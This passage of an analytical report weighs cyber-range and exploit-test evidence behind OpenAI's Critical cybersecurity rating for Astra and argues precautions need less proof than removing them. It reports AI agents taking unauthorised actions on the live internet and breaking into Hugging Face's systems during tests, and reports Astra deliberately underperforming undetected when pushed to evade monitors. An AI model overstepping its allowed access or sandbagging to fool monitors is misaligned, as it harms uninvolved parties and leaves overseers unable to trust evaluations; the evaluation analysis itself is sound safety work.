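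Testing can also harm people who never agreed to take part. The unauthorised actions on the live internet described earlier happened during AISI's July comparison of two ranges. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as Mythos 5, took some of them. In another case, agents taking a cyber test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its security.

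Isolation lowers the risk but changes what the test measures. AISI kept Zero Energy off the internet, and Irregular tested Astra without public internet access. A real attacker can look up recent software fixes or email employees, so an isolated test may underestimate what the model could do. For most purposes, the lower risk justifies this limitation. Testers can also put saved copies of public websites and simulated email accounts inside the isolated network, which restores some of these opportunities without exposing anyone else.

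### Does the evidence support OpenAI's Critical rating?

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, and gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating in November. In December, according to Thesis9, AISI said that its Zero Energy results supported the rating. Either zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems or novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets are enough for the rating.

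| Evidence | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, and OpenAI's version with 20 newer flaws | Turning known flaws in one browser engine into working attacks; Astra also found and used two unknown flaws | Other software |
| OpenAI's expert-led tests | Finding unknown flaws and building working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system | "Many" critical systems; how much the experts contributed |
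| Irregular's 226 challenges | 86 successes on real products with no planted flaws | Fully hardened targets, where Irregular saw no successful attacks |
| AISI's Zero Energy tests | Complete attacks on one hardened network with no planted route | Other networks, live responders and breaking in from outside |

OpenAI's own tests are the most relevant evidence for the first condition. Astra's attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file, a step that Irregular's browser challenge did not require. OpenAI also reports that Astra took less than 12 hours to build an attack on the operating system that gave an ordinary user full control. These results show that Astra can develop zero-day exploits for at least two hardened products.

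Success against two products is fairly strong evidence about "many systems" if the phrase means many computers, because one flaw in a widely used operating system can expose every computer that runs the same version. It is weak evidence if the phrase means many different products. If OpenAI had drawn the two at random from all hardened critical systems, succeeding on both would put a lower bound of 22% on the success rate, which could still mean hundreds of systems, but OpenAI doesn't present them as a random sample.

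OpenAI reports that Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite challenges. This result counts against any claim that Astra can break into most fully hardened products, but it does not refute the rating. Even if the seven challenges were a random sample, seven failures would only put an upper bound of 35% on Astra's success rate, so Astra might still be able to solve a substantial share of similar challenges.

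The second condition doesn't include the word "many", so a single good example provides much of the evidence needed. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, which rules out luck, and AISI saw them form and test hypotheses and build their own tools. The phrase "end-to-end" is harder to justify. Thesis9 reports that AISI itself said the router fault effectively started the models in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. "Hardened" is also open to dispute, since nobody was defending the network.

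AISI's statement is reasonable if the second condition means that a model can do this to at least one well-configured network, but it provides little evidence about how many such networks are at risk. AISI published its results three months after OpenAI first rated Astra Critical, so they are a later outside check and were not part of the original case.

None of this evidence shows how likely a disaster is. The scenarios OpenAI uses to plan its safeguards include disrupting industrial equipment and a multibillion-dollar break-in at international financial institutions. Singh and colleagues point out that a cyber range can't support conclusions about physical safety unless it connects a break-in to its physical consequences. Zero Energy simulates an office network, so it can't support such conclusions.

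### Why a precaution needs less proof

A developer deciding whether to add safeguards has to compare the costs of two mistakes. Let C be the cost of safeguards, L the loss if a dangerous model has none, and e the share of that loss that the safeguards would prevent. Adding them has the lower expected cost when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds

C / (e × L)

If the loss is 20 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it, the developer should add them if the probability that the model can beat hardened targets is above 10%. A scientist needs to be much surer than that to claim that the model can beat them.

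OpenAI reasoned this way in August 2026, when it tightened security because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that when someone searches test logs for dangerous behaviour, a few confirmed incidents may be enough for a safety finding, and the searcher should worry most about missing one. Constantin reports that after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now, even though nobody had tested the models against a staffed company.

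Precautions also have drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that its extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own networks. If a developer sets the probability required to trigger precautions so low that every capable model exceeds it, the test results no longer affect the decision, and defenders lose access to useful tools.

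Removing safeguards because a model is supposedly harmless requires much stronger evidence. To show that a model can compromise fewer than about 10% of hardened targets, testers would need it to fail on all 29 of 29 randomly drawn targets, and they would need to run it enough times on each that they were unlikely to miss a success. They would also need to know that the model was trying. When researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors in tests, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected.
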